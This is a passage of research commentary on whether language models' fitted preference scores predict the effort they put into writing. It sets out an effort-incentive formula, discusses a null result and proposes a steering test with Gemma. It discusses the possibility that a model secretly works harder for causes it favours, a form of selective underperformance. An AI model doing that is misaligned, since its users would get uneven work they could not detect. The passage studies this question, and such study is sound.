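To choose between two outcomes, a model only has to rank one above the other. To work harder for the better one, it has to do more. Let u be how much an outcome counts for the model, p(e) the chance of winning the competition with effort e, and k(e) whatever makes the model hold back effort. A model that responded to the incentive would choose e to maximise

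p(e) × u − k(e)

If nothing makes the model hold back (k is zero), it should do its best for any outcome with a positive u, however small. A salaried translator can have firm opinions about two charities and still translate both their leaflets with equal care. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that training models to be helpful makes them perform well whoever benefits.

The models wrote better when urged to make an effort, but this doesn't necessarily mean they had been holding back, because the appeal also changed the request. A model asked for the strongest possible essay may write a longer and more elaborate one because that is now the assignment.

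Preference scores have an arbitrary zero point, so an outcome in the bottom third of a ranking can still be good. In the domains about saving lives it always is, since even the lowest-ranked option saves someone. When the outcome is good, both versions of the prompt give the model a reason to write well. A better test would offer outcomes that the model, judging by its choices, would give something up to prevent, and that its developers haven't trained it to refuse.

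So the null result is evidence against reading the fitted scores as goals that the model will work towards, at least for these seven models and for single pieces of writing. The models may still have preferences in the sense of dispositions to choose, which the scores predicted well. Zhou and Ackerman infer that apparently misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern". This is reasonable if the worry is that a model will secretly put more effort into causes it favours. It is less reassuring when people ask models to make the choice, because ranking applicants by nationality, for example, is itself harmful.

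For preferences between tasks, researchers could test effort more cleanly with Gemma. They could steer the words of a single writing task up or down along the preference direction, which changes how readily Gemma chooses the task without changing the assignment. Judges could then compare the resulting writing with writing produced by steering along a random direction at the same strength. If the writing improved only when the task was steered up along the preference direction, the scores would predict both choice and effort.
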